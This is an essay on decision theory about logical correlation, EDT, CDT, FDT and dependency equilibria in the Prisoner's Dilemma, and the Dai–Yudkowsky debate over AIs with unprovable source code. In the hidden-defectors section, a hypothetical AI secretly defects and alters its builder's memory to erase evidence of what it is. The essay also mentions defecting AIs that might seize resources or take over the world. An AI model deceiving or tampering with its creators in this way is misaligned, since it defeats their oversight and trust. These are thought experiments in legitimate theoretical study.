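A common physical cause is harder to tell apart from logical correlation. A falling barometer is evidence of a storm because low air pressure causes both, but someone who already knows the air pressure learns nothing more about the storm from the barometer. The calculators may also have a common cause, such as a person who typed the sum into both. But someone who knew every keystroke and every wire in both machines could still learn something about one display from the other if they hadn't worked out the sum. The machines don't need a shared history either. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine humans and aliens who discover arithmetic independently and build calculators that agree.

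The two calculators might also both be pink. If the owner in Paris had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink, so their colours match only by coincidence.

Most pairs of reasoners are less alike than two calculators. Suppose two accountants learned from the same manual and must decide whether a client can deduct an expense, but one also applies an extra rule about small businesses. If one answers yes, the other is more likely to answer yes, since they share most of the reasoning. How much more likely depends on whether the extra rule changes the answer in this case, which nobody knows before working through it. Counting the steps they share isn't enough to predict whether they will agree, because a single different step at the end can reverse the answer.

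### Probabilities for a fixed calculation

In standard probability theory, every logical truth has probability 1. The sum of 6288 and 1048 follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so a perfect reasoner is certain of it without a calculator. Once the person in the example does the sum, the correlation disappears, although the calculators haven't changed. The person now gives each calculator a 99 per cent chance of showing 7336, and looking at one no longer changes that probability for the other.

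A deterministic decision procedure with a fixed input has only one possible output. An agent that could instantly see the output of every procedure would find no logical correlation between them, because it would have nothing left to learn. An agent that does find logical correlation must assign intermediate probabilities to mathematical statements whose truth is already settled. This breaks the standard rule that logical truths have probability 1 and contradictions have probability 0, but people do it all the time. Yudkowsky and Soares note that mathematicians comfortably reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction.

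### Playing against an exact copy

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, counts many things as replicas of an agent, including an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer and beads on an abacus. The replica can choose before, after or at the same time as the agent, as long as neither choice influences the other.

Lewis sides with CDT. He would defect even against an exact copy with the same information, however certain he was that they would choose alike.

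Followers of EDT reply to the dominance argument that one can compare acts column by column only if the columns are independent of the acts. The lecture notes *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* give the example of a student who divides the future into "will pass" and "won't pass" and finds that not studying is better in both. Everyone agrees that her reasoning is wrong, because studying makes passing more likely. Followers of CDT require causal independence, which holds in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so they accept the column-by-column comparison there. Followers of EDT require probabilistic independence, which fails completely against an exact copy. In that case x = 1 and y = 0, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting 0.

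FDT gives the same two values by another route. Yudkowsky and Soares write the three theories as three ways of calculating the expected payoff of an act a:

- **EDT:** E(payoff | my act is a)
- **CDT:** E(payoff | do(my act is a))
- **FDT:** E(payoff | do(my procedure outputs a))

The "do" operator comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation. It sets one variable, recalculates everything that depends on that variable and leaves the rest unchanged. CDT sets the agent's act, and the copy's choice stays the same because it doesn't depend on that act. FDT sets the output of the procedure, which both players' choices depend on, so both change.

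EDT and FDT can disagree even about an exact copy. Suppose the agent is 99.9 per cent sure that its procedure outputs "defect", and that each player independently does the opposite of its procedure's output 1 per cent of the time. If the agent cooperates, the most likely explanation is a malfunction, which is no evidence about the copy. The copy then has about a 10 per cent chance of cooperating, against 1 per cent if the agent defects. The gap is less than 1/3, so EDT recommends defecting. If the agent were instead evenly unsure of the output at the start, the chances would be 98 and 2 per cent, and EDT would recommend cooperating. The starting belief doesn't matter under FDT, which supposes each output in turn. The copy has a 99 per cent chance of cooperating if the procedure outputs "cooperate" and a 1 per cent chance if it outputs "defect", so FDT recommends cooperating.

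Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this objection to EDT with an agent that takes $1 rather than $100 because it believes it would take the $100 only if a cosmic ray had struck its brain. An evidential decision theorist can answer that an agent shouldn't be nearly certain of its choice before it has deliberated. That seems a fair answer to this example, but it makes EDT's advice depend on the agent having sensible beliefs about itself.

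Yudkowsky and Soares object that an agent following CDT evaluates an impossible situation. After defecting against an exact copy, the agent explains that if it had cooperated, it would have cooperated alone, even though it knows that the copy always chooses as it does. Leslie (1991) imagines an exact double in another half of the universe and argues that he need only throw a stone here to get a bird killed there. He calls this "quasi-causing", which isn't true causation but is just as good for making sure that something happens. Lewis could accept every fact in these stories but would deny that they bear on what the agent should hold fixed when it compares its acts.

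### A copy with an unknown difference

Now suppose the other agent differs from this one in a single respect, and this agent doesn't know what the difference is. Let m be the probability that the difference doesn't affect this choice. If it does, we still need to know what the other agent does instead.

If the difference matters, the other agent might cooperate with some fixed probability, whatever this agent's procedure outputs. The calculation is then the same as in Daley and Sadowski's model, with m in place of α, so EDT recommends cooperating if m is above 1/3. Alternatively, the difference might reverse the other agent's choice. In that case, m is equivalent to the accuracy of a player who copies the choice it predicts, and EDT recommends cooperating only if m is above 2/3. An agent that thinks the difference has an even chance of mattering should therefore cooperate in the first case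 and defect in the second.

Lewis's measure, which covers both cases, is the average of the agent's confidence that the two will decide alike if it cooperates and its confidence that they will decide alike if it defects. Cooperating has the higher conditional expected payoff if this average exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the payoff a player gives up by cooperating divided by the payoff the other player gains. With the payoffs used here, r is 1/3 and the average must exceed 2/3, which is equivalent to the condition on x − y. Lewis notes that if the average is below this threshold, all conceptions of rationality agree on defecting. He is willing to call even that case a version of Newcomb's problem, but Sobel, in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, maintains that only some prisoners' dilemmas are Newcomb problems side by side.

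CDT recommends defecting for every value of m. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) uses the correlation directly in FDT's calculation. If the two agents' decisions are 80 per cent correlated, an agent that supposes its own procedure outputs "cooperate" gives its opponent an 80 per cent chance of cooperating. If the opponent is equally likely to match a defection, cooperating is worth 1.4 and defecting 0.6. EDT gives the same values from the same figure. But FDT was supposed to improve on EDT by ignoring merely statistical correlations, like the colours of the calculators, and a figure of 80 per cent doesn't show which kind of correlation it measures.

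### Which computations depend on one's own

Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation that FDT requires "subjunctive dependence". When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares describe this as several implementations of one function giving the same results for logical rather than causal reasons, even in counterfactual cases. Subjunctive dependence concerns what else would be different if the function had a different output, whereas logical correlation is a feature of somebody's probabilities.

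If a function outputs "cooperate" on some input, it does so by logical necessity, so supposing that it outputs "defect" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is 7337. This causes no problem when the players are exact copies, because the supposition clearly applies to both, but when their procedures are only similar, someone has to decide how much supposing a different output for one should change the output of the other.

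Suppose two agents run the same long calculation, which gives cooperation a score. One cooperates if the score is above 0, and the other only if it is above 0.1. The true score is 0.6, so both will cooperate, though neither knows it yet. When the first agent considers defecting, it can suppose that the score came out below 0. The other agent would then defect too, so y is 0 and cooperating looks best. The first agent can instead suppose that the score is unchanged and only its own last step, comparing the score with 0, came out differently. The other agent's choice then stays the same, so x equals y and defecting looks best. The code and the facts are the same under both suppositions, and the formula for FDT doesn't determine which one to use.

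Yudkowsky and Soares deal with this by requiring that the agent be given a graph that specifies how changing the output of one procedure would affect everything else. CDT also needs a graph, but Pearl and others have worked out how to infer causal graphs from observation and experiment. Nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. According to *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a full specification of FDT would need a theory of logical counterfactuals and of "algorithmic similarity".

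In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about which function a system computes. His example is a foreign calculator that prints a minus sign wherever ours prints none, and omits it wherever ours prints one. If people there read the sign as we do, the calculator computes a different function from ours. If they read it the opposite way, it computes the same function, even though its wiring is the same under both readings.

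A defender of FDT can reply that the name of the function doesn't matter, as long as the agent knows how the two outputs are related. An agent that knew the other's output would always be the opposite of its own could use x = 0 and y = 1. This works for a systematic difference such as a reversed sign, but not for the two agents with different thresholds, where the agent doesn't know how the outputs are related.

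Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical, since people do reason about logical impossibilities and notice when others are predicting them. But their example of the mathematicians supports only a weaker claim. Mathematicians who wonder about the twin prime conjecture don't know whether it is true, and they ask what else they would believe if they learned it was false. This is conditional probability applied to logical facts, and some functional decision theorists hope to use it to build an evidential version of FDT, which would use x and y directly. Yudkowsky and Soares defend a different form of FDT, and there is no agreement on what it recommends to an agent facing a procedure similar but not identical to its own.

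### The tickle defence

Shared motives can also make two choices agree. Suppose that in half of all families both siblings are generous, and in the other half both are selfish. Generous people cooperate 90 per cent of the time and selfish people 10 per cent, and given their temperament, the siblings choose independently. For someone who doesn't know her own temperament, x is 0.82 and y is 0.18, and EDT recommends cooperating with her sibling. But if she knows that she is generous, she knows that her sibling is too, and her own choice is no further evidence of what her sibling will do. Then x and y are both 0.9, cooperating is worth 1.7 and defecting 2.7, so EDT recommends defecting.

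Ellery Eells used this idea in the 1980s to defend EDT against the smoking lesion problem. In that problem, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. EDT seems to recommend not smoking, because smoking is evidence of the lesion. According to the "tickle defence", the lesion works through a desire that the smoker can feel, like a tickle, and once she has noticed the desire, acting on it is no further evidence of the lesion. With this defence, EDT no longer advises against smoking, but the same reasoning counts against cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If two agents' choices are evidence about each other only because the agents share motives, an agent that knows its own motives should defect, as CDT recommends.

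The defence assumes that agents know their motives before they choose. Eells thought it unrealistic to suppose otherwise. Yudkowsky and Soares agree with him about the smoking lesion, and think philosophers should abandon the example. They add that nobody would smoke in a population of EDT followers, so smoking and the lesion wouldn't be correlated.

However, an agent can know its desires, its beliefs and even its source code without having worked out what it will choose, just as someone can know which keys were pressed on a calculator without knowing the sum. In the siblings example, the part of each choice that temperament didn't determine was independent noise. With exact copies, what remains unknown once the motives are known is the result of a calculation that both copies run, so x stays at 1 and y at 0 until the calculation ends.

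In Eells's stronger version, an agent also notices which way its deliberation is heading. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that this version can be seen as pushing the probability of taking only one box in Newcomb's problem down to zero, so that EDT recommends taking both. I doubt that this works against an exact copy. The copy has the same inclination at the same stage, and the two will still choose the same way, so knowing the inclination doesn't make their final choices independent.

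Some correlations remain when an agent knows herself perfectly. In a case that Yudkowsky and Soares take from earlier work by Soares and Benja Fallenstein, an honest and accurate predictor knows whether a house has termites that would cost its owner $1 million. The predictor sends the owner a letter demanding $1,000 only if the house has no termites and she will pay, or it has termites and she won't. Once she has the letter, paying is conclusive evidence that there are no termites, however well she knows herself, because whether the predictor sent it depended on her choice, not her motives. So EDT recommends paying, although paying does nothing about termites. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against EDT. The case also shows that the tickle defence can't always make EDT agree with CDT.

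### Dependency equilibrium

In a game, both players have beliefs about how their choices are linked, and these beliefs should be consistent with each other. Spohn's *Dependency Equilibria* (2007) represents both players' beliefs with one joint distribution, which gives a probability to each pair of choices. The distribution is a dependency equilibrium if every act that either player takes with positive probability has at least as high an expected payoff as any of that player's alternatives. Each act's expected payoff is calculated using the probabilities of the other player's choices given that act.

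Take this distribution:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| **Defect** | 1/6 | 1/3 |

Each player cooperates with probability 1/2, so x = (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3 and y = (1/6)/(1/2) = 1/3. The expected payoff is 3 × 2/3 − 1 = 1 for cooperating and 3 × 1/3 = 1 for defecting. Since these are equal, both acts may have positive probability, and the distribution is a dependency equilibrium.

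Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium, an older and much better known concept, also allows the players' choices to be correlated. A mediator draws a pair of choices from an agreed distribution and tells each player only its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if neither player gains by disobeying. If the mediator used the table above and told a player to cooperate, the player would expect the other to cooperate with probability 2/3. Obeying would be worth 1, but disobeying would be worth 3 × 2/3 = 2, because the other player's instruction stays the same. Defecting is better by 1 whatever the other has been told, so the only correlated equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection. The two concepts can give different results for the same distribution because Aumann's players don't treat their own disobedience as evidence about what the other player will do.

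The table shows one of a family of symmetric dependency equilibria. Suppose each player cooperates with probability c, strictly between 0 and 1, and each outcome in which only one player cooperates has probability 2c(1 − c)/3. Then x − y is exactly 1/3, and both acts have an expected payoff of 2c. The family therefore includes an equilibrium for every expected payoff strictly between 0 and 2. Mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium, because every Nash equilibrium is one.

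When mutual cooperation is certain, the probabilities given defection are undefined. Spohn handles this with a sequence of distributions that approach certainty. In each one, both players defect with probability 1/r and both cooperate otherwise, with r growing along the sequence. At every step x is 1 and y is 0, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting 0, and mutual cooperation passes the test.

If the sequence had treated the rare defections as independent of the other player's choice, y would have approached 1 and defecting would have been better. The definition requires only that some suitable sequence exists. It therefore assumes a correlation, without deriving it from anything about the players, and checks whether their choices are rational given that correlation. Treutlein (2023) proves in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* that only the Nash equilibria remain if the players'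 choices are independent throughout the sequence.

Spohn acknowledges this weakness. He had the idea 24 years before the 2007 paper but put it aside because he doubted that it made sense. Two simultaneous choices that each depend on the other look like a causal loop. He answers that the players' decision situations, meaning their beliefs, desires and intentions, may have a common cause, and that the players believe in this cause rather than in a loop. They remain free to break the link and defect, or to maintain it and cooperate. A follower of CDT will ask why anyone would maintain the link when breaking it raises their payoff by 1, and the 2007 paper only sketches an answer.

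A later paper, *Dependency Equilibria Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems*, goes further towards explaining where such beliefs come from. It shows that some simple rules for revising beliefs can lead players into a shared dependency equilibrium. Treutlein suggests that agents need no earlier contact. If their procedures and situations are similar enough, their choices may depend on each other logically without a common cause, unless the similarity itself counts as an abstract common cause.

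### Agents that are unsure whom they face

Treutlein studies cooperation between agents in distant parts of a very large universe, who can't communicate and may want different things. He extends Spohn's concept to cover uncertainty about the other agents. Each player has a type, which represents its values and circumstances. A player knows its own type and uses it to form beliefs about the others' types. The joint distribution gives the probability of each combination of choices given each combination of types. Treutlein interprets these probabilities as beliefs rather than coin tosses, because agents tossing separate coins would make independent choices.

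In one of his examples, there are two equally likely types, and players of the same type always act alike. A compromise act gives 2 to every player, including the one who performs it. A selfish act gives 3 to every player of the actor's own type, including the actor, and nothing to the other type. With only two players, the expected payoff is 4 from compromising and 4.5 from acting selfishly, even if the two types' choices match perfectly. A player who compromises loses 1 directly and another 0.5 on average, because the other player may be of the same type and would then compromise too. The expected gain is only 1, from the chance that the other player is of the opposite type.

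With more players, the direct loss from compromising stays at 1 while everything else grows with their number. With ten other players, the compromise is worth 22 and the selfish act 18, and the compromise is worth more whenever there are more than two others. Even with perfect correlation between the types, cooperation in this game therefore also depends on how many other players there are and how likely they are to want something different.

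To account for doubts about similarity, Treutlein splits each type into agents that run the same or an equivalent decision procedure and agents that don't, and assumes that the two groups choose independently. Each possible gain from cooperating is then weighted by the probability that the other agent belongs to the first group. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here, and with perfect matching inside that group, this probability must exceed 1/3 for cooperation to be the better choice, just as m had to when the different copy ignored the agent's output. Treutlein doubts that the independence assumption is entirely realistic. An agent might think, for instance, that agents in the second group are more likely to defect if it cooperates, which would raise the threshold.

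The model also assumes that all players share the same beliefs about how each type will choose. Treutlein considers this too restrictive unless something aligns their beliefs, such as repeated interaction or agents simulating each other.

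## The dispute over agents that cannot prove their source code

In 2009 Wei Dai, who had just outlined updateless decision theory on the LessWrong forum, posed a puzzle there. A powerful being asks two capable people to design one AI each. The AIs first face some problems alone, including Newcomb's problem, and then play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma against each other without access to each other's source code. Each designer receives their own AI's total score. Dai thought people could rationally defect in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and he concluded that the designers should make their AIs defect too, even if this meant adding an exception to an otherwise timeless or updateless algorithm.

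Eliezer Yudkowsky asked what was wrong with two TDT agents cooperating. Dai replied that he wanted them to cooperate as much as anyone did, but that the rules made mutual defection inevitable unless someone found a way for agents to prove their source code. He didn't think it was enough to know that two capable designers would probably arrive at the same decision theory.

### The case for building a defector

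Dai made his argument over several comments. Put in order, it goes like this:

1. An agent can't prove what source code it runs, and agents can fake almost any evidence about their code.
2. Other agents will therefore treat a builder's AI the same way whatever code it really runs.
3. So the builder's choice of code makes no difference to whether the other AI cooperates.
4. Whether or not the other AI cooperates, an AI that defects earns 1 more than an AI that cooperates.
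5. The builder should therefore build an AI that defects.

Someone can accept that two TDT agents would cooperate if they met and still find this argument persuasive, because the builder decides whether to submit a TDT agent at all.

Dai disliked having to write an exception into the code, so he also proposed an AI that always does what its creator would have wanted. It works out what response its creator, given unlimited time and using their own decision theory, would have listed for the present situation in a table covering every situation. He called this "exceptionless decision theory", or XDT. He conjectured that an XDT agent built by a follower of TDT behaves exactly like a TDT agent, while one built by a follower of CDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem but defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This removes the exception from the AI's code, but only because the AI inherits its creator's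 view of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so it does not settle what the creator should do.

### Whether a causal decision theorist would convert

Yudkowsky expected many agents that start with other decision theories to end up with TDT. Suppose that at 7 a.m. a CDT agent expects to face Newcomb's problem later, with a predictor that will look at its source code after 7. If the agent rewrites itself now to take only one box, it causes the predictor to see a one-boxing agent and fill that box, so CDT itself recommends the change. But the rewritten agent would follow TDT only with predictors that looked after 7, and would still take both boxes if the predictor had seen its code perfectly at 6:59. Yudkowsky thought that common sense would reject this cut-off and apply TDT regardless of when the predictor looked.

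Dai pointed out that the change helps the CDT agent only because somebody looks at its code. Suppose the agent expects to meet a TDT agent that can't examine it. The TDT agent's choice then doesn't depend on what the CDT agent turns itself into. If the CDT agent converted, it might cooperate where it would have defected, lowering its payoff by 1 with no benefit. It would therefore convert for Newcomb's problem but keep defecting unconditionally in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Dai suspected, but did not prove, that a CDT agent would never convert completely if it saw any chance of meeting an agent that couldn't know or guess its code.

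Yudkowsky objected that Dai had assumed the answer by holding the other player's choice constant, just as two-boxers do when they hold the boxes' contents constant. But the question was what a CDT agent would do by its own standards, and a CDT agent does hold the other's choice constant. Dai said Yudkowsky was applying TDT before the agent had adopted it. Yudkowsky agreed that pure CDT agents don't become pure TDT agents, but replied that people aren't pure CDT agents. Most feel some pull towards taking one box if the stakes are high enough. So Dai's argument explains why a committed CDT agent would stay as it is, but someone who hasn't settled on a decision theory needs a different reason to defect.

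### Guessing the output of unseen code

Yudkowsky's main reply concerned step 3. Dai had said that the two designers' decisions were logically independent, but he had also predicted that both would defect, because he expected each to follow the same reasoning and see that defecting was the smart choice. Yudkowsky thought these claims contradicted each other. The designers' decisions are physically independent, but so are two calculations of the factors of 123,456 in distant galaxies, and we expect those to agree. Anyone who predicts that nearly everybody will defect is already guessing the outputs of source code they haven't seen and treating them as correlated. According to Yudkowsky, Dai missed this because he thought modelling another agent was a formal procedure that required poring over its code.

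This is a good objection to Dai's claim of independence, but a confident prediction that everyone will defect doesn't establish dependence either. People might all defect for unrelated reasons, such as habit, spite or a misreading of the rules. Then x and y are both 0, and an agent that cooperates loses 1. Or they might all defect because they follow the same argument that the agent is considering. If that argument led to cooperation, they would all cooperate, so x is 1 and y is 0. An observer would see everyone defect in either population.

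Yudkowsky accepted the first half of this. He wrote that if most agents choose for many different reasons, the rare TDT agents should defect. But he thought that intelligent species would follow similar lines of reasoning, and that watching a few of them play would be evidence about whether they do. However, someone persuaded to cooperate by his argument has reasoned a step further than people who stop at the dominance argument. Their choice is evidence about others who take the same step, but it is much weaker evidence about everyone else.

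He also corrected the idea that TDT agents simply cooperate with one another. Under his general rule, a TDT agent cooperates if and only if, given what it knows, supposing that its algorithm outputs "cooperate" makes the other agent's cooperation sufficiently more likely. The agent averages over all the algorithms it might be facing and over what each of them might know. The threshold depends on the payoffs. With the payoffs used here, the rule is the familiar condition that x − y exceed 1/3, where x is the probability that the other agent cooperates supposing that the algorithm outputs "cooperate", and y is the probability supposing that it outputs "defect". An agent can apply the rule without knowing anyone's source code, as long as it has some probability distribution over opponents.

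A TDT agent therefore often defects. Yudkowsky said that it defects against any agent whose choice doesn't depend on the TDT agent's choice, and against another TDT agent that wrongly believes it is facing an independent opponent. It also defects if the other agent's builder probably slipped in an exception. It would even defect against people who cooperate out of honour, because honour doesn't make their cooperation depend on what the TDT agent chooses. Yudkowsky concluded that a builder doesn't need to add an exception, since a TDT agent will defect whenever the builder has good reason to want it to.

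Dai answered that within any one world, an XDT agent that always defects can't do worse than a TDT agent if nobody can tell them apart. He granted that a world full of such XDT agents does worse than a world full of TDT agents.

### Hidden defectors

To show what could go wrong with cooperation among skilled builders, Dai imagined that one of them suffers a brain lesion that makes him unknowingly defect in Prisoner's Dilemmas but leaves his other abilities intact. If everyone else cooperates, he earns 3 in every game while they earn 2 when they play each other. Someone who deliberately built a defecting AI in a world of cooperating ones would have the same advantage, and Dai thought this AI might take over the world.

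One commenter replied that the man with the lesion had just got lucky. Nobody can imitate him by deciding to have a lesion, because that would be a decision to defect, and people who think alike would make it too. The others also have little reason to respond, since with 100 players, one of whom certainly defects, cooperating is still worth about 1.97 to each of the others. Yudkowsky agreed that the man might win, provided that his lesion was unpredictable and rare. If TDT agents can foresee that an agent will defect, they defect against it. If enough builders hide defectors among their AIs, TDT agents can no longer be confident of meeting their own kind, so they defect against everyone. With the payoffs used here, this happens once defectors make up two thirds of the population.

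Dai then changed the example from an accident to a deliberate plan. In this version, Yudkowsky is right and persuades everyone except Dai himself, who is too stupid to see it. Dai pretends to be persuaded and builds an AI that behaves like TDT except that it defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma. As soon as it runs, the AI alters Dai's memory so that he sincerely believes he built an ordinary TDT agent, which destroys the last evidence that he didn't. It then beats every other AI. Dai asked why he should change his mind and give up this win. He added that such a builder was likely to exist, because somebody was bound to share his intuition and resist Yudkowsky's arguments.

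Yudkowsky's requirement that the defector be unpredictable doesn't fully answer this. TDT agents can predict that some builders will cheat without knowing which ones. If they know that 10 per cent of the AIs they meet are hidden defectors, they still cooperate, because cooperating is worth 1.7 to them and they would get 0 if they all defected. Each hidden defector earns 1 more than they do. To prevent this, they would have to identify the defector, which Dai's first premise rules out.

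By this stage the two were closer than the length of the exchange suggests. Dai restated his position in eleven steps, and Yudkowsky accepted seven of them. Both men therefore held that:

- TDT agents should cooperate within an identifiable group if a large enough share of its members run TDT and everyone knows that share;
- the necessary share rises with the damage that defectors can do;
- the share of AI designers who would adopt TDT is an empirical matter, and probably not close to 100 per cent;
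- TDT agents that can't recognise each other will cooperate in some games and not in others;
- AIs that don't run TDT will do better than those that do, although the damage to the latter will be limited.

On the second point, Dai considered a case where defectors can use their winnings to reproduce or seize more resources. The necessary share must then be close to 1, because a single defector could start a chain of gains that ends with defectors owning everything.

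They still disagreed about how common TDT would be. Dai thought that evolution couldn't produce it and saw no reason for evolved minds to adopt it if they discovered it, so he expected a TDT agent to defect against an AI of alien origin. Yudkowsky agreed that TDT was too elegant to have evolved, but thought that many kinds of mind would reach it by reflection. He was content to let AIs calculate the exact proportion.

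### Builders with different intuitions

Dai next tried to model the disagreement. In a universe where nobody can prove their source code, some intelligent species find Yudkowsky's view obvious and build TDT agents without further thought. Others find Dai's view obvious and build XDT agents that defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a third kind of species, which includes humans, intuitions vary, and some individuals have no strong intuition or prefer to settle the question formally. Dai counted himself and the other participants among these individuals.

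Dai argued that an undecided builder's choice can correlate only with the choices of TDT agents and other undecided builders. If undecided builders are rare, their decision barely changes how often TDT agents cooperate, so they should build defectors. But nobody knows how rare they are. He therefore suggested building an AI that would estimate the proportions and then choose its own decision theory.

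Dai didn't put numbers on the model, so the arithmetic here is an addition. Let t be the share of AIs that are committed conditional cooperators, and d the share that come from undecided builders, who all decide alike. The rest always defect. The AIs meet at random and can't tell each other apart, but they all know the shares and can work out what the undecided builders chose. The conditional cooperators then act together. If they make up a share f of the population, x is f and y is 0 for each of them, so they cooperate if f exceeds 1/3.

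If t alone is above 1/3, the committed AIs cooperate whatever the undecided builders do. If the undecided builders all build defectors, each gets 3t. If they all build conditional cooperators, each gets 3(t + d) − 1, which is larger if d exceeds 1/3.

If t is below 1/3 and the undecided builders choose defectors, there are too few conditional cooperators, so everyone defects and gets 0. If they choose conditional cooperators, the share of conditional cooperators rises to t + d. If that exceeds 1/3, the conditional cooperators all cooperate and each of their builders again gets 3(t + d) − 1, which is more than 0, so the undecided builders do better by choosing conditional cooperators.

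| t | d | Payoff from building defectors | Payoff from building conditional cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Dai's conclusion that a small group should build defectors is correct in the first row but not in the third, where the same small group decides whether anyone cooperates at all. Undecided builders therefore have less reason to build cooperators when half the population is already committed than when 30 per cent is. However, the result in the third row depends on the AIs knowing the shares quite precisely. If they think t + d might be only 0.3, they may defect even if the undecided builders build cooperators.

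Dai soon added that an undecided builder's choice might also correlate with other people's intuitions, since intuitions come from unconscious computations that may resemble explicit reasoning. This would make the effective group larger. Suppose that t is 0.4 and d is 0.2, which on its own is too small to justify building a cooperator. If the group's choice also raises each remaining builder's probability of building one by 40 percentage points, the total share of cooperators rises by 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.36. This is just above 1/3, so building a cooperator is now justified.

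Dai could not resolve one remaining problem. Unless builders' decisions correlate perfectly, some will build cooperators and others defectors, and those who build defectors will earn more. In the second row of the table, undecided builders earn 1.7 by building cooperators, but anyone who could build a defector without affecting the others' choices would earn 2.7. Dai asked how building a defector could then be the wrong decision. He also wondered whether anyone could make sense of such problems without a formal theory of logical correlation.

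### Unequal bargains

Dai and Yudkowsky both assumed that two TDT agents will cooperate if each knows that the other is a TDT agent and that the other knows the same about it. Vladimir Nesov, another participant, disagreed. He thought that adopting a timeless theory only makes cooperation possible, and that whether the agents cooperate depends on exactly what they know about each other.

Nesov pointed to outcomes in which one player cooperates for certain and the other cooperates with probability q. With the payoffs used here, the first player gets 3q − 1 and the second gets 3 − q, so both do better than under mutual defection if q is above 1/3. None of these outcomes can be improved for one player without making the other worse off. The players therefore face a bargaining problem, and Nesov saw no good reason to expect them to settle on both cooperating for certain.

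Exact copies with the same information can avoid this problem. Nothing determines which copy gets the better side of an unequal bargain, so they would have to assign the sides at random. Each would then expect the average of the two payoffs, 1 + q, which is highest when q is 1. But agents that are only similar may know of differences between them, and each can look for a reason why the other should accept the lower payoff. Another comment in the exchange noted that even agents with the same algorithm can reach different decisions if their states differ.

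Both players still prefer all of these bargains to mutual defection, so Nesov's objection doesn't restore the case for defection. But it does mean that x can remain undetermined even when the players know each other's decision theory. A player who expects the other to insist on q = 0.6 faces a different choice from one who expects full cooperation, although both believe they are facing a TDT agent.

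### A few causal agents among many timeless ones

In August 2009 Dai found what he considered a clean example of TDT losing to CDT. Two of three players are TDT agents that can't modify themselves, and a human designs the third. The TDT agents read the third player's source code. Then two of the three, chosen at random, play a Prisoner's Dilemma without knowing whom they are facing. If the designer submits a CDT agent, each TDT agent that plays has an even chance of facing the other TDT agent. Its expected payoff is 0.5 from cooperating and 0 from defecting, so it cooperates. The CDT agent defects and gets 3 whenever it plays, while a TDT agent in its place would get 2. Even a designer who follows TDT should therefore submit a CDT agent.

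Yudkowsky found this interesting but asked how the two TDT agents had got there if submitting a CDT agent is always the sensible choice. He also asked what would happen if the two TDT agents decided to defect whenever the third player was a CDT agent. Each would lose 0.5 by doing so, but a designer who foresaw their defection would submit a TDT agent instead.

The same threat could work in a large population. With t = 0.5 and d = 0.1, the undecided builders prefer to build defectors, which earn them 1.5 instead of 0.8. If the committed cooperators refuse to cooperate unless their share reaches 0.6, defectors earn nothing, and the undecided builders should build cooperators. But the undecided builders could also commit to defectors first. The committed cooperators would then get 0.5 if they cooperated anyway and 0 if they carried out the threat. Yudkowsky was very unsure whether such threats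 would work. He called who moves first among timeless agents an open problem and compared it to the game of chicken, where a driver can throw the steering wheel out of the window.

He conceded that members of a small group whose choices correlate only with each other's might get away with defecting. However, an agent can't join such a group on purpose. If it decides to base its choice on random noise to separate itself from a large group, the others in that group have the same reason to do this and will do it too. And if every small group concludes that it can safely defect, the small groups are reasoning alike and so form one large group.

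Dai returned to the puzzle in 2023 in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, where it is one of seven open problems. Most agents in a population use TDT or UDT, but a few use CDT, and nobody can identify them. The agents meet at random to play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. If 90 per cent are conditional cooperators, f is 0.9, so the conditional cooperators cooperate and earn 3 × 0.9 − 1 = 1.7 on average. The CDT agents defect and earn an average of 3 × 0.9 = 2.7.

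If the proportions were reversed, the UDT agents would be only 10 per cent of the population and would defect like everyone else. All agents would earn 0, so a UDT minority would get none of the advantage that a CDT minority has. The UDT agents in the first population still have no reason to change, because if one of them concludes that it should defect, the others will too, and their payoff will fall from 1.7 to 0. But a CDT agent has no reason to become a UDT agent, and Dai thinks this removes a major argument that UDT is an advance.

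The puzzle is especially awkward for people who judge decision theories by their results. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in a critique of functional decision theory, says that Yudkowsky and Soares measure the rationality of a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, people who take one box nearly always end up far richer, and Yudkowsky and Soares count this in favour of taking one box. Schwarz thinks it is rational to take both, although most people who do so leave with $1,000. By the same measure, defecting looks rational in Dai's population, since the defectors end up 1 ahead. Defenders of UDT can reply that its agents make the best choice available to them and that the CDT agents merely benefit from their position. But two-boxers explain the wealth of one-boxers in much the same way.

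In the discussion of *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, one commenter argued that an agent always benefits when others think its choice correlates with theirs and it knows otherwise, just as it benefits from being able to cheat when everyone believes it can't. On this view, the CDT agents earn more because they are disguised. Dai answered that nobody is deceived, because everyone knows how many CDT agents there are. Nobody is deceived about the population as a whole, but each CDT agent still benefits from being indistinguishable from a cooperator. If the others could identify it, they would defect against it and it would earn 0. A UDT agent that nobody could identify, and whose choice was independent of everyone else's, would also defect and earn 2.7. The advantage therefore comes from being both unrecognised and independent, and CDT matters only because it makes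 an agent's choice independent.

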